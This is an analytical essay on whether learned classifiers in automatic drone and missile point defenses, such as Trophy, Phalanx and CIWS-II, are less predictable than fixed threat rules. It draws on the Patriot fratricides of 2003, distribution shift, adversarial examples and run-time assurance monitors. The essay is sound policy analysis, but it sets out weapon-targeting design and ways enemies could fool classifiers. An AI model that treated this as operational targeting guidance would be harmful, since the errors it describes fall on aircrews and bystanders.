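Edda, a small American turret, works at much shorter range. It listens for propellers, then uses a camera and a trained visual model to aim a shotgun at drones between 10 and 100 meters away, according to *Edda / AI POINT DEFENSE*, the product page of its maker, 9 Mothers. A drone flying at 30 meters per second crosses that zone in three seconds. Edda is intended for use against several drones, and an operator could hardly approve each shot, but 9 Mothers does not say on the page whether anyone has to. A shotgun at least limits the harm from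 a mistake, because small pellets lose speed quickly.

Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* reports that the Pentagon is testing Edda against groups of drones. The head of 9 Mothers told Shephard that the turret had completed many tests but would not give details. The company gives its technical paper, which covers the engagement envelope and field-test results, only to military buyers and large contractors that sign a confidentiality agreement. Others therefore can't check what Edda will fire at or how often it is wrong, though buyers may know.

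### What has changed on tanks

In an active protection system, any learned software that classifies threats has an unusually direct effect, because the crew has no time to review its labels. Rafael's claims about Trophy are therefore the most important of the manufacturers' claims, but they are also among the vaguest. Egozi reports in *AI Supercharges Rafael's TROPHY Active Protection System* that Rafael has added AI throughout sensing and decision-making. The AI is supposed to improve detection, classification and interception, shorten the time to the "fire-control decision", and combine data from different sensors. The main aim is to stop drones and missiles that attack from above.

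The article contains no test results and does not identify which steps use a trained network. "AI" could mean a classifier that decides whether an object is a drone. It could equally mean software that sharpens the radar picture or calculates the interception point, either of which would leave the old threat rules in place. The article also reports a contract worth about €330 million to put Trophy on Leopard 2 tanks for four European countries, but does not establish that those tanks will get the AI version.

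Trophy's ability to hit drones is better documented, though no public source links it to machine learning. In Calibre Defence's account of the 2024 tests, Rafael's representative did not mention AI. In one live-fire test, Trophy intercepted a large jet-powered drone in a nearly vertical dive. Such a drone moves more like a missile than a quadcopter, so engineers might have made the interception possible with better overhead coverage and a modest change to the speed limits. A hovering quadcopter would have been a better test of recognition.

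Rafael needed only minor hardware changes, but this doesn't show whether it added a learned classifier, because it could have added a small one through a software update. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on propeller echoes has only about 53,000 parameters, few enough for modest computers to run.

It is also unclear whether Elbit's Iron Fist uses a learned classifier, since none of the reports cited here mentions one. Each vehicle carries radars, infrared cameras and launchers that fire small explosive interceptors. A company video shows the system destroying quadcopters and small fixed-wing drones, but TWZ's *Iron Fist Active Protection System For Armor Can Shoot Down Drones* notes that it is unclear when the tests took place or what changes made them possible. The drones in the video approach on level paths and at about 45 degrees, and none dives straight down. According to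 Shephard's *Armed drone protection to be added to Iron Fist and Trophy*, the Israeli defense ministry had urgently asked the makers of both systems for protection against drones, and an unnamed ministry source called the tests successful. The U.S. Army has since signed a $228 million contract for more Iron Fist systems.

Hanwha Systems, a South Korean company, is at an earlier stage. Its current active protection system mainly stops rockets and guided missiles. An upgraded version, due for tests in 2027, will have launchers that can point higher and new software to detect slow drones. Sengupta (2026), in *WDS 2026*, asked for more details about the software but got none. The software might use a learned classifier, a lower speed threshold, or a propeller filter like the one in the Russian patent.

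All three makers advertise that their systems can deal with drones, but only Rafael attributes part of its improvement to AI. Arena-M's reported kills near Dobropillia suggest that a maker's claim to deal with drones is not evidence that AI improved its system.

### Naval guns

No public document appears to describe a learned classifier in Phalanx's firing logic. The U.S. Navy's latest large order, worth $205.1 million, came in September 2025. *RTX Raytheon to upgrade shipboard air defense gun with infrared sensors* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) describes the work, which runs until January 2029, as overhauls, conversions and equipment that bring older mounts up to the Block 1B version. An operator can use Block 1B's infrared camera without any recognition software.

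The lack of a document is only moderate evidence that no such classifier exists. The Navy keeps Phalanx's speed limits secret and could keep a software change secret too. But manufacturers now tend to advertise AI, and in June 2026 the Navy's aviation command was still asking small businesses for research on machine learning that detects, tracks and classifies drones (NAVAIR, 2026). NAVAIR described the need in terms of human operators who must identify drones quickly and accurately. The Navy might fund such research even if it had a working classifier at sea, but the request suggests that it did not consider the problem solved.

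Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* describes adding machine learning to ships with Aegis, the larger system that controls a warship's long-range missiles, so that they can adapt without a full software upgrade. Adapting this way creates its own testing problems. Aegis is not a close-in weapon, and the company's account does not cover Phalanx.

South Korea is designing a close-in gun, CIWS-II, from scratch to replace the Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper on new warships. Its engineers could therefore have built in a learned classifier without having to fit it to an old computer. Naval News' *South Korea's LIG Nex1 to provide new CIWS-II to ROK Navy* (2021) mentions a "specialized targeting algorithm" for the 30-millimeter gun, but that phrase could describe almost any fire-control software, including the kind Phalanx has had since 1980.

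Later accounts emphasize the sensors. Yang visited the factory and reports in *Targeting Ground Drones After Naval Interception Systems* that the new radar updates a target's position ten times a second, compared with once a second for older mechanical radars. A drone flying at 30 meters per second therefore moves 3 meters between updates instead of 30, which makes its turns much easier to follow. A camera system helps track and identify targets. The makers plan to finish development by 2027 and put the gun into service by 2030.

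To counter groups of drones, the plan relies on better ammunition. Bizhankook's *UAE Shows Unusual Interest in CIWS-II Currently Under Development by LIG Nex1* describes rounds that release a spreading cloud of fragments in front of the target. These rounds make a drone easier to hit but don't help identify the target as a drone. That may be enough at sea for a while, but LIG Nex1 also wants to sell a land version to protect runways and power plants, where there would be more birds and civilian drones around the gun and more people below its line of fire.

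### Is learned software replacing the rules?

A learned classifier replaces rule-based logic only if the weapon previously selected targets automatically using written rules, the classifier now selects them, and the old rules are no longer enough to keep an object outside the envelope. No system in the table is publicly known to meet all three conditions.

Phalanx meets the first condition, but there is no sign that it meets the second. Trophy also meets the first, and Rafael's claims could mean that it meets the second, but nothing shows that Rafael removed or loosened the speed and course tests to accommodate a classifier. Engineers may well have loosened the tests so that drones would pass them, but that would be a rule change whether or not they also added learned software.

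CROWS and Bullfrog do not meet the first condition, because guns of this type had no automatic threat logic to replace. Until recently, a soldier looked through the sight, decided what was a target and pulled the trigger. The software now searches for targets, recognizes them and aims, leaving the soldier to give approval. Sky Sentinel takes over more of the gunner's work and may leave only the monitoring.

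Most of the documented change is in machine guns that used to need a gunner and are now becoming automatic point defenses, with learned recognition from the start. "Replacing rule-based logic" is therefore a poor description of the public record. It fits least well for the older automatic defenses, whose long service made full automation acceptable. The newly automated guns have no forty-year record of their own, but UNITED24 Media still introduces Sky Sentinel by comparing it to Phalanx.

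Public sources probably overstate the use of learned classifiers in some systems and omit it in others. Companies have a commercial reason to call ordinary software AI, so some advertised classifiers may be ordinary software. Militaries have reasons to hide how a weapon picks its targets, so an older system could already be using an unannounced classifier. An omission would matter more, because an active protection system or a naval gun in automatic mode would act on the classifier's labels without anyone approving the shot.

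## Is a learned classifier less predictable than a fixed rule?

An officer who puts a gun in automatic mode needs to know beforehand what it will fire at. How far a learned classifier gets in the way of that depends on what "predictable" means. The word has at least three senses:

- repeatable: the same input always produces the same output;
- readable: engineers can state which inputs will make the weapon fire;
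- foreseeable: users can tell what the weapon is likely to do in a particular place.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tried to clarify the vocabulary with *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 study by Arthur Holland Michel. The study's press release, *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), describes "significant ambiguity" about what it means to call an intelligent system predictable. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarizes the study's finding that predictability is not static and can't be measured in the same way everywhere. It depends partly on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system. This is true of foreseeability, but much less so of the other two senses of predictability.

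Once training ends, a network's internal numbers no longer change, so the same spectrogram gets the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some computers. But a radar never records exactly the same signal twice, because noise alters every measurement. Noise affects fixed rules too. If a rule sets a minimum speed of 150 meters per second, an object flying at that speed might measure 149 on one sweep and fail, then measure 151 on the next and pass. Engineers know that this happens only near the limit, and they know where the limit is, but they don't know in advance which spectrograms lie close to a network's decision boundary.

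Learned classifiers and fixed rules differ most in readability. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on propeller echoes takes three images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. If each value can be any of 256 brightness levels, the number of possible inputs has more than 360,000 digits. An engineer can calculate the network's answer to any one input, but cannot summarize all its answers in a rule like "faster than 150 meters per second".

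*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that in most autonomous weapons, the software compares sensor data with a target profile that people defined in advance. With fixed rules, that profile is the list of limits, whereas with a classifier, people choose the word "drone" and training determines which echoes count as one. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, similarly warns that more complex target recognition makes it harder to understand what might trigger an attack.

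Researchers in explainable AI, which the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood describes as a growing field, try to recover some of this understanding. Their software might, for example, highlight the blade flashes that raised a "drone" score, or show that the score came from a patch of background. That would help engineers find mistakes, but it explains only one decision at a time and doesn't give them a list of what will trigger fire.

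| | Written limits | Classifier after training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable? | Yes | Yes |
| Readable? | Yes | Only one input at a time |
| Foreseeable? | If users know the limits and the local traffic | If local objects resemble those in training and tests, or nothing harmless is in range |

As the bottom row suggests, users can sometimes predict what a weapon will do even if they can't read the rules it follows. For example, they can easily predict how a gun with an opaque classifier will behave on an empty firing range where only target drones are flying. Even a gun with just three written limits can still surprise them over a busy airfield.

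### When conditions differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it meets in use. A second study by Holland Michel, *Known Unknowns*, is about such mismatches. According to its abstract in a UNIDIR publications list (2021), war makes it hard to collect data that match those from development, so a system may not perform in the field as it did in tests. The study calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure that some will occur but can't know what they will be. In its announcement, UNIDIR quotes Holland Michel as calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

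Engineers can foresee some of the conditions that could mislead a drone classifier, so "unforeseeable" is partly too strong. Attack drones carry loads, which change their propeller echoes, so a network trained only on empty drones would receive a different signature in combat. Engineers can prepare for this by recording loaded drones, and they can also record drones in wind, in rain and with other radar settings. The danger is that they will omit a condition nobody thought of, because the list of possible conditions has no natural end.

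Shift can also concentrate errors in one class while barely changing average accuracy. At other radar settings, Yang and colleagues' network lost little accuracy on average, but in one round it often mistook one drone model for another. A user who saw only the average would have missed this. Shift can also make a classifier do no better than guessing, as happened with unfamiliar recordings in the benchmark of drone radio signals.

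Infrared cameras record differences in heat, so a warm motor stands out much more against a cold sky than against a sunlit hillside. A classifier trained on winter recordings might therefore do worse in summer. A fixed speed threshold does not have this problem, since 30 meters per second is the same speed in any season, but the number of harmless objects that fly that fast varies from place to place.

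Self-driving cars provide the best public record of learned recognition outside the laboratory, because American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while a car drives itself. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorts the San Francisco crashes into four general types, beginning with missed detections. Most American development and deployment has taken place there, so the cars missed things in the surroundings their developers knew best. Point defenses have no comparable public record, and they have to recognize objects that an enemy keeps changing.

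### High scores for unfamiliar objects

Users could cope with shift more easily if the classifier gave low scores to anything unlike its training data. Often it does not, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a classifier measures only the spacing f, in hertz, between the lines in an object's radar spectrum, and that training on birds and drones has produced this formula:

drone score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f − 40) / 16))

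The numbers are invented, but the formula is the two-class version of the one that real networks use.

| Object | Line spacing | In the training data? | Drone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, 8 wing beats a second | 8 Hz | Yes | 0.12 |
| Drone with slow rotors | 88 Hz | Yes | 0.95 |
| Drone with faster rotors | 168 Hz | Yes | 0.9997 |
| Cooling fan, 9 blades turning 40 times a second | 360 Hz | No | 0.999999998 |

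The fan is the object least like anything in training, but it gets the highest score. The score measures how far an object lies on the drone side of the formula's 40-hertz boundary, not whether the training data contained anything similar.

A real network has many layers and a curved boundary, but in the most common designs its raw outputs also change linearly once the input is far enough from the training data, so the same thing can happen. Engineers usually rescale each image to a fixed range of brightness, which limits how far an input can be from the training data but does not make unfamiliar patterns more like familiar ones.

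A weapon might exclude the fan because it is not moving, but the same rule would exclude a hovering drone. An operator who sees a score of 0.999999998 is also less likely to look again than one who sees 0.6, even though a second look is badly needed here.

### Mistakes that an enemy wants

An enemy can cause a shift on purpose. In the best-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and an image-recognition network then labeled it an ostrich. The policy article *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) is named after this demonstration.

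The experiment shows that a network can classify ordinary images accurately and still misclassify images that are almost identical to them. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the researchers could use the network's internal numbers and change individual pixels. An enemy has to make a moving drone fool a radar or camera from a distance, usually without a copy of the software, though it could get one from a captured vehicle. Using two kinds of sensor makes deception harder, since the same disguise has to work on both.

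Deception makes a classifier less predictable because its average error rate in tests no longer indicates its error rate in battle. A classifier that misses 1 percent of drones in tests may miss nearly all of an enemy's drones if the enemy has found an appearance that it misclassifies. The enemy can also trick the classifier into firing at harmless objects, which uses up the defense's ammunition.

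An enemy can also deceive a system that uses fixed rules. Ships have used chaff against radars for decades, and anyone who learns a system's minimum speed can fly below it, as small drones normally do. Engineers can see such gaps by reading the rules and decide whether to accept them. With a classifier, both the engineers and the enemy have to search for the gaps.

### Checking for unfamiliar objects and correcting the scores

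Engineers can add separate software to detect unfamiliar inputs. One common approach is to measure how far an object is from the training examples. In the example above, suppose the drones in the training data had an average line spacing of 128 hertz, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 20. The fan, at 360 hertz, is almost 12 standard deviations from the average drone. It is even further from the birds, measured by their smaller standard deviation. A check that flags anything more than three standard deviations from both groups would catch the fan. Real systems apply the same idea to many of the network's internal numbers at once.

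Another approach is to train several networks separately and flag any object that they classify differently. This can miss the fan, because networks trained on the same birds and drones may all extend the boundary in the same way. The simplest check, which flags objects whose highest score is low, certainly misses the fan.

The distance check has a more basic limitation, because unfamiliar objects are not always harmless. The small drone that Vovchuk and colleagues measured produced its line at 340 hertz, or 430 with a load. If the training data contained only larger drones, the check would flag this one as well as the fan. Yet the classifier would label the small drone correctly, for the same reason that it mislabels the fan. The crew can learn from a flag that the training data doesn't support the score, but not whether the label is correct.

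The weapon then needs instructions for handling flagged objects. A gun with an operator can show the operator each one on a camera. An active protection system has no time for that, so someone has to decide beforehand whether it fires or holds. If it holds, any new drone model gets through until engineers have collected examples. If it fires, the check does nothing to prevent false engagements.

The check also has a drawback on ordinary days, because it flags some familiar objects. If engineers set it so that 95 percent of them pass, it will flag 50 of the 1,000 birds in the earlier example every day, and one of the two daily drones about once every ten days.

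Calibration reduces the gap between a classifier's scores and its actual accuracy. The simplest method divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to scores, and chooses the constant that makes the scores best match the results on examples kept out of training. Raw outputs of 3.5 for "drone" and 0 for each of two other classes give a "drone" score of 0.94. Dividing the outputs by 2 lowers the score to 0.74, which would be right if about three-quarters of the objects given that score were drones.

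This makes the threshold formula, which needs a true probability, more trustworthy. It does not improve the classifier's ability to tell a bird from a drone, because the class with the highest score stays the same. It also helps little with the fan, whose score falls only from 0.999999998 to 0.99995. Because the constant comes from familiar data, it is reliable only for similar data. Even on similar data, the correction can give disappointing results, as it did with Karahan and Şanlıöz's radar network.

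Spazian and colleagues conclude more generally that technical measures against such failures may not fully work or may add risks of their own. They think limited autonomy, for specific tasks under specific conditions, could still be feasible and lawful. A short-range defense against drones is closer to that description than most autonomous weapons are.

### How written criteria shot down two friendly aircraft

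The comparison so far overstates the advantage of fixed rules, because it assumes that someone reads them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system with a much longer range than a point defense, shot down two friendly aircraft. Engineers had written its threat criteria by hand.

Shortly before three in the morning local time on March 23, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The crew of a Patriot battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

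According to the British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because it fitted the system's criteria for one. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification reply. Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them "very broad". The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

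The criteria were one of several contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no sign of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

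U.S. Central Command, however, attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both accounts can be true, because a working transponder would have saved the aircraft and tighter criteria might have saved it too.

On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defense, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers in standby, so that someone could take a second look. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference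 with the radar. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

The Tornado's track was real, but the criteria were too loose. In the F/A-18's case the track was false, so tighter criteria might not have helped, and a learned classifier working from the same track could have made the same mistake.

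Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Critics now often use that word for neural networks, but Hawley applied it to rules that people had written. The Tornado case also shows that a flaw in readable rules can go unnoticed. Anyone with the criteria and the published approach to the Kuwaiti base could in principle have compared the two before the war. Afterward, the inquiry could at least point to the criteria and recommend changes. With a learned classifier, investigators might have learned only that descending Tornados were a problem.

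A classifier might have done better on the night if it had used details of the echo, since a Tornado is about 17 meters long and an anti-radiation missile is usually four or five. But engineers would have needed recordings of hostile missiles, and such recordings are scarce. The inquiry recommended tighter written criteria, which it thought would be enough of an improvement.

### Fewer mistakes or foreseeable ones

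A system that rarely makes errors per observation can still direct a large share of its engagements at friendly aircraft, as Patriot did. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, and estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even with only one million observations, two wrong shootdowns is an error rate of two per million. But Patriot had only nine engagements against real missiles in the same campaign, so, as Hawley notes, two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, better sharing of information between air defenses, and measures such as safe return corridors, rather than a lower error rate alone.

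Against small drones, a classifier can easily beat a loosened minimum-speed rule on average. Tong and colleagues' network mislabeled about 3 percent of birds, whereas a minimum speed of 5 meters per second would have accepted most of them as targets. The network missed a fifth of the drones, many of which the speed rule would presumably have caught, but a gun that fires at most birds soon runs out of ammunition for drones.

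The policy paper *Through a Glass, Darkly* lists reliability and predictability as separate aspects of transparency in military AI. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, treats them as more closely related. It argues that only a law of physics is absolutely predictable and that degrees of predictability can in theory be expressed as probabilities. If so, a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time is highly predictable, whether or not anyone can understand how it reaches its results.

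But a person can act on a foreseeable mistake before it happens. What matters to the people near the gun is the number of errors left after they have taken precautions:

errors left = errors × (1 − share that users can prevent)

Suppose friendly drones have to work close to a vehicle with an automatic point defense. If the defense uses a fixed speed limit, their pilots can avoid being fired on by slowing down as they approach. If it uses a classifier, they can't take a similar precaution unless they know what makes it misclassify their drone as an enemy's. Birds won't adjust their behavior to either system. The numbers below are invented.

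| Objects and software | Errors a day | Share users can prevent | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, lowered speed limit | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Birds, classifier | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Friendly drones, lowered speed limit | 20 | 95% | 1 |
| Friendly drones, classifier | 4 | 25% | 3 |

For birds, the method with fewer errors on average is better. For friendly drones, the speed limit causes five times as many errors as the classifier but less damage, because pilots can avoid most of them by staying under the limit. The classifier would do less damage if it made only one error a day, or if pilots in combat could not keep to the limit. Enemy pilots could also slow down, so the speed limit works only while they don't know it or can't attack that slowly.

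An average error rate also counts every error equally, although a burst fired at a gull wastes a few bullets and one fired at a helicopter can kill its crew. Boulanin and colleagues write that users need "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects. A low error rate on birds can make users reasonably certain about how much ammunition the weapon will waste on them, but it is almost no evidence about whether the weapon will fire at helicopters if the test data contained none.

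### One fault in every copy

If a classifier mislabels a certain drone at a certain angle, it will do so on every vehicle in the army that runs the same program, whereas human lookouts differ in the mistakes they make.

The loss of the F/A-18 shows how shared errors can mislead people. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile, and a second battery then detected it and made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The official summary it quotes says the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But both batteries had the same type of radar and presumably the same criteria, so their errors could have had a common cause, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

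Shared faults also change what an average means. Imagine two designs, each fitted to 100 vehicles:

- Design A makes independent errors. Each vehicle has a 2 percent chance of a false engagement on any day, so the fleet averages two a day.
- Design B makes no errors on most days. On one day in 100, something unfamiliar appears, such as a new type of friendly drone, and every vehicle fires at it. The fleet averages one a day.

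Design B makes half as many errors as design A on average. But design A should have a day with ten or more false engagements only about once in 80 years, while design B has a day with 100 three or four times a year. An enemy who discovers what causes those days can make them happen more often.

Written rules have this problem too, since every copy of a system can contain the same limits. The Patriot criteria were generic, and another battery with the same settings might well have classified the Tornado the same way. But a fault in a written rule is more likely to be found in advance. If the minimum target speed is set too low, the system will flag gulls the first day they are around, and an engineer can find the error even sooner by reading the rule. A fault shared by every copy of a classifier may stay hidden until an unfamiliar object arrives.

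Armies could give different vehicles different classifiers, or require two sensors to agree before firing. Separately trained networks help only if their training data also differ, and each version needs its own testing. Redundancy can also make supervision worse. Spazian and colleagues warn that it may add complexity and lead operators to trust the system too much, as the second report did at Karbala.

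For an individual vehicle, a lower average error rate can justify less readable software. For a whole fleet, the worst case also matters. A commander might accept a hundred bursts fired at gulls, but not every gun in a column firing on the first friendly helicopter of a type the classifier has never seen.

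## Can fixed limits around the classifier keep the envelope narrow?

Engineers can surround a classifier with fixed limits so that its label alone can never make the gun fire. How much this helps depends on whether they keep the old limits or loosen them so that the gun can engage drones.

Let G be the set of tracks that pass the old fixed rules, and C the set that the classifier labels as threats. Let G' be a larger set that engineers create by loosening the rules, for example by lowering the minimum speed. Everything in G is also in G'. There are then three ways to combine rules and classifier:

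- Replacement: the gun fires at every track in C.
- Veto: the gun fires only at tracks in both G and C.
- Widening: the gun fires only at tracks in both G' and C.

With a veto, a track that fails any of the old rules is outside G, so the gun cannot fire at it whatever label the classifier gives. The old guarantee therefore holds even if the classifier is badly trained or an enemy has learned to fool it. The new risk is that the classifier will label a real missile as harmless and the gun will not fire at it.

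Widening the set from G to G' leaves the formula unchanged but loses the old guarantee. The gulls, and every other harmless object in G' but outside G, are now protected only by the classifier.

### One week of tracks

The invented gun from the earlier example fires only at objects that are approaching, will pass within 200 meters of the ship, and are moving at 150 to 1,000 meters per second. Its engineers create G' by lowering the minimum speed to 10 meters per second and keeping the other tests. The table lists everything that comes within range during one imaginary week.

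| Tracks | Number | In G? | In G'? | Labeled as threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missiles | 10 | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Attack drones, 12–30 m/s | 20 | No | Yes | 19 |
| Hovering drones that drop grenades | 2 | No | No | 2 |
| Friendly jets flying straight at the ship | 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The ship's own helicopter coming in to land, 20 m/s | 20 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Helicopters passing 2 km away | 40 | No | No | 1 |
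| Gulls heading for the ship, 12 m/s | 1,000 | No | Yes | 10 |

The next table counts the mistakes. Its last column gives the worst case for false engagements, in which the classifier labels everything a threat.

| Design | False engagements | Missed threats | Worst case for false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules, no classifier | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Replacement | 13 | 2 | 1,062 |
| Veto | 1 | 23 | 2 |
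| Widening | 12 | 4 | 1,022 |

With the veto, the gun spares one friendly jet, but it lets one missile through and stops none of the drones. Drones are the reason for adding a classifier, so a veto on the old rules keeps the guarantee but leaves the gun unable to stop them. A veto makes more sense for a gun whose rules let it fire at too many harmless objects.

Widening stops 19 of the 22 drones but also makes 12 false engagements, against ten gulls, one jet and the ship's own helicopter. The remaining rules protect only the helicopters passing at a distance, so widening is only slightly better than replacement, and its worst case is almost as bad.

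Engineers can reduce the risk by relaxing the rules less. A minimum speed of 25 meters per second would keep the gulls and the landing helicopter out of G', but it would also exclude any attack drone whose pilot flies below that speed.

### How aircraft engineers limit software they cannot verify

In run-time assurance, aircraft engineers put simple limits around complicated software. A complex component does the work while a much simpler one, which engineers can verify, monitors it and takes over if it is about to break a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the complex component was a student pilot. The pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's automatic ground-collision system calculated that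 the plane was about to crash, rolled its wings level and pulled up.

Whatever the cause of the dive, the monitor needs only the aircraft's motion, a terrain map and one recovery maneuver that works. Engineers can therefore verify it once and leave it alone when they change the complex component. For this reason, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) permits upgrades to the complex component after certification. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor increases confidence in safety, but engineers still need some confidence in the component itself.

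In a point defense with a veto, the classifier is the complex component, G is the monitor, and holding fire is the recovery maneuver. Unlike pulling up, which almost always makes a diving aircraft safer, holding fire is dangerous when a missile is coming. The monitor can therefore guarantee that the gun will not fire outside its envelope, but not that the ship will be safe.

The other difference matters more for widening the envelope. A monitor has to check safety with simple measurements, but no simple measurement separates a drone from a gull. If one did, engineers would use it as a rule and not need the classifier.

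Research on self-driving cars has reached the same limit. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design that pairs learned vision with a conventional program that detects obstacles by laser. The program is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. From this, engineers can calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists. A car can brake without knowing whether the obstacle is a pedestrian or a trash can, but a gun should not fire at every detected object.

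Bansal and colleagues also report that certification standards bar the safety layer from using unverified output from learned software, because faults could spread into the layer meant to catch them. They prove that some exceptions are safe, such as using a learned lane detector whose errors do not affect obstacle detection. Widening the envelope would not fit that exception, because the label that protects the gull is the output that needs checking.

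### Limits that do not depend on the label

Engineers can add limits based on direction, height, time or ammunition. Each limit is a further condition for firing, so it can only reduce false engagements and increase missed threats. These limits are useful because they work even when the classifier's label is wrong.

The ship's own helicopter could approach through a corridor that the gun may not fire into. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a Raytheon presentation (Martin, 2007), lists "programmable & dynamic no-engage sectors" among the features such a defense needs. A corridor 30 degrees wide leaves a twelfth of the horizon undefended. If the crew forbids fire there only during the week's 20 landings, at five minutes each, the gap is open about 1 percent of the time. Fewer than one in a thousand drones arriving at random times from random directions would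 come through it. But an enemy who watches the helicopter return could send a drone in behind it.

A gun on a vehicle might fire only at angles more than 10 degrees above the horizon, to keep its bullets away from infantry. It then cannot hit a drone 100 meters away flying lower than about 18 meters, and many attacking drones fly that low.

If the crew limits automatic mode to a two-hour window each day, and gulls arrive evenly throughout the day, the gun fires at about one gull a week instead of ten. But drones that arrive without warning outside that window get through.

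Suppose an ammunition cap lets the gun engage three slow targets before someone has to reset it. On a day when the classifier labels every gull a drone, the gun fires three times instead of about 140. But in an attack by six drones it stops after three, and an enemy can send cheap decoys first to use up the allowance. A cap also doesn't protect a helicopter that is the first target.

The type of ammunition also affects the harm. Martin describes rounds for the land-based Phalanx that destroy themselves if they miss, and claims that these rounds eliminate collateral damage. Self-destruction protects people on the ground from falling rounds, but not the crew of a friendly aircraft that the gun hits.

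The gun can hold fire when the classifier's score is low or the object looks unfamiliar. This limit is weaker than the others because it relies either on the classifier, which gave the cooling fan a nearly perfect "drone" score, or on a check trained on the same data.

In the imaginary week, the corridor is the most valuable of these limits. It protects the helicopter whatever label the classifier gives it, as long as the pilots stay inside the corridor. No corridor can protect the gulls, because they come from everywhere, but shooting a gull does much less harm than shooting down the helicopter.

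### Fast targets for the computer, slow ones for a person

A fourth design treats fast and slow targets separately. The gun fires automatically at everything in G, as before, without using the classifier. For tracks in G' but outside G, the classifier only alerts an operator, who looks at a camera image and decides whether to fire.

Phalanx already works roughly this way. The U.S. Navy describes it as fully automatic against anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft, and Martin puts slow-flying helicopters and aircraft under a separate "surface mode".

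In the imaginary week, the operator would get 30 alerts, for 19 drones, ten gulls and the ship's helicopter. Suppose the operator approves 18 of the drones and one of the gulls. The gun then makes three false engagements, against that gull and the two friendly jets it would also have hit under the old rules. It misses four threats, the same number as with widening, but none of them is a missile.

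The difficulty is where to draw the line. A target leaves enough time for approval if its speed is no more than

distance available / (time to decide + time to aim and fire)

ARI, an American AI policy group, proposed in a 2026 paper that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with an exception for time-critical defenses. The proposal draws on research, some of it about drivers of automated cars, in which people understood almost nothing of a situation in under about three seconds and gained little after about seven. Findings about drivers are only a rough guide to how gunners would perform. If a drone has to cover 500 meters and the gun needs two seconds to aim and fire, there is time for a five-second decision as long as the drone flies no faster than about 70 meters per second. If the radar first detects the drone 200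 meters away and the gun has to stop it at least 100 meters away, the limit falls to about 14 meters per second.

Jet-powered drones can therefore be too slow for the old rules but too fast for an operator to assess, and small drones that appear late leave the operator no time at any speed. Someone has to decide in advance what the gun does when time runs out. Holding fire lets those drones through, while firing on the classifier's label widens the envelope for such targets, which will include a gull that suddenly appears nearby.

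A better solution for jet-powered drones is to lower the minimum speed for automatic engagement to 60 meters per second, which would admit many of them and no gulls. It would also admit light aircraft and some helicopters, so it suits places where no friendly or civilian aircraft are flying. There is no similar solution for small drones that appear late, which are the more common threat to a vehicle.

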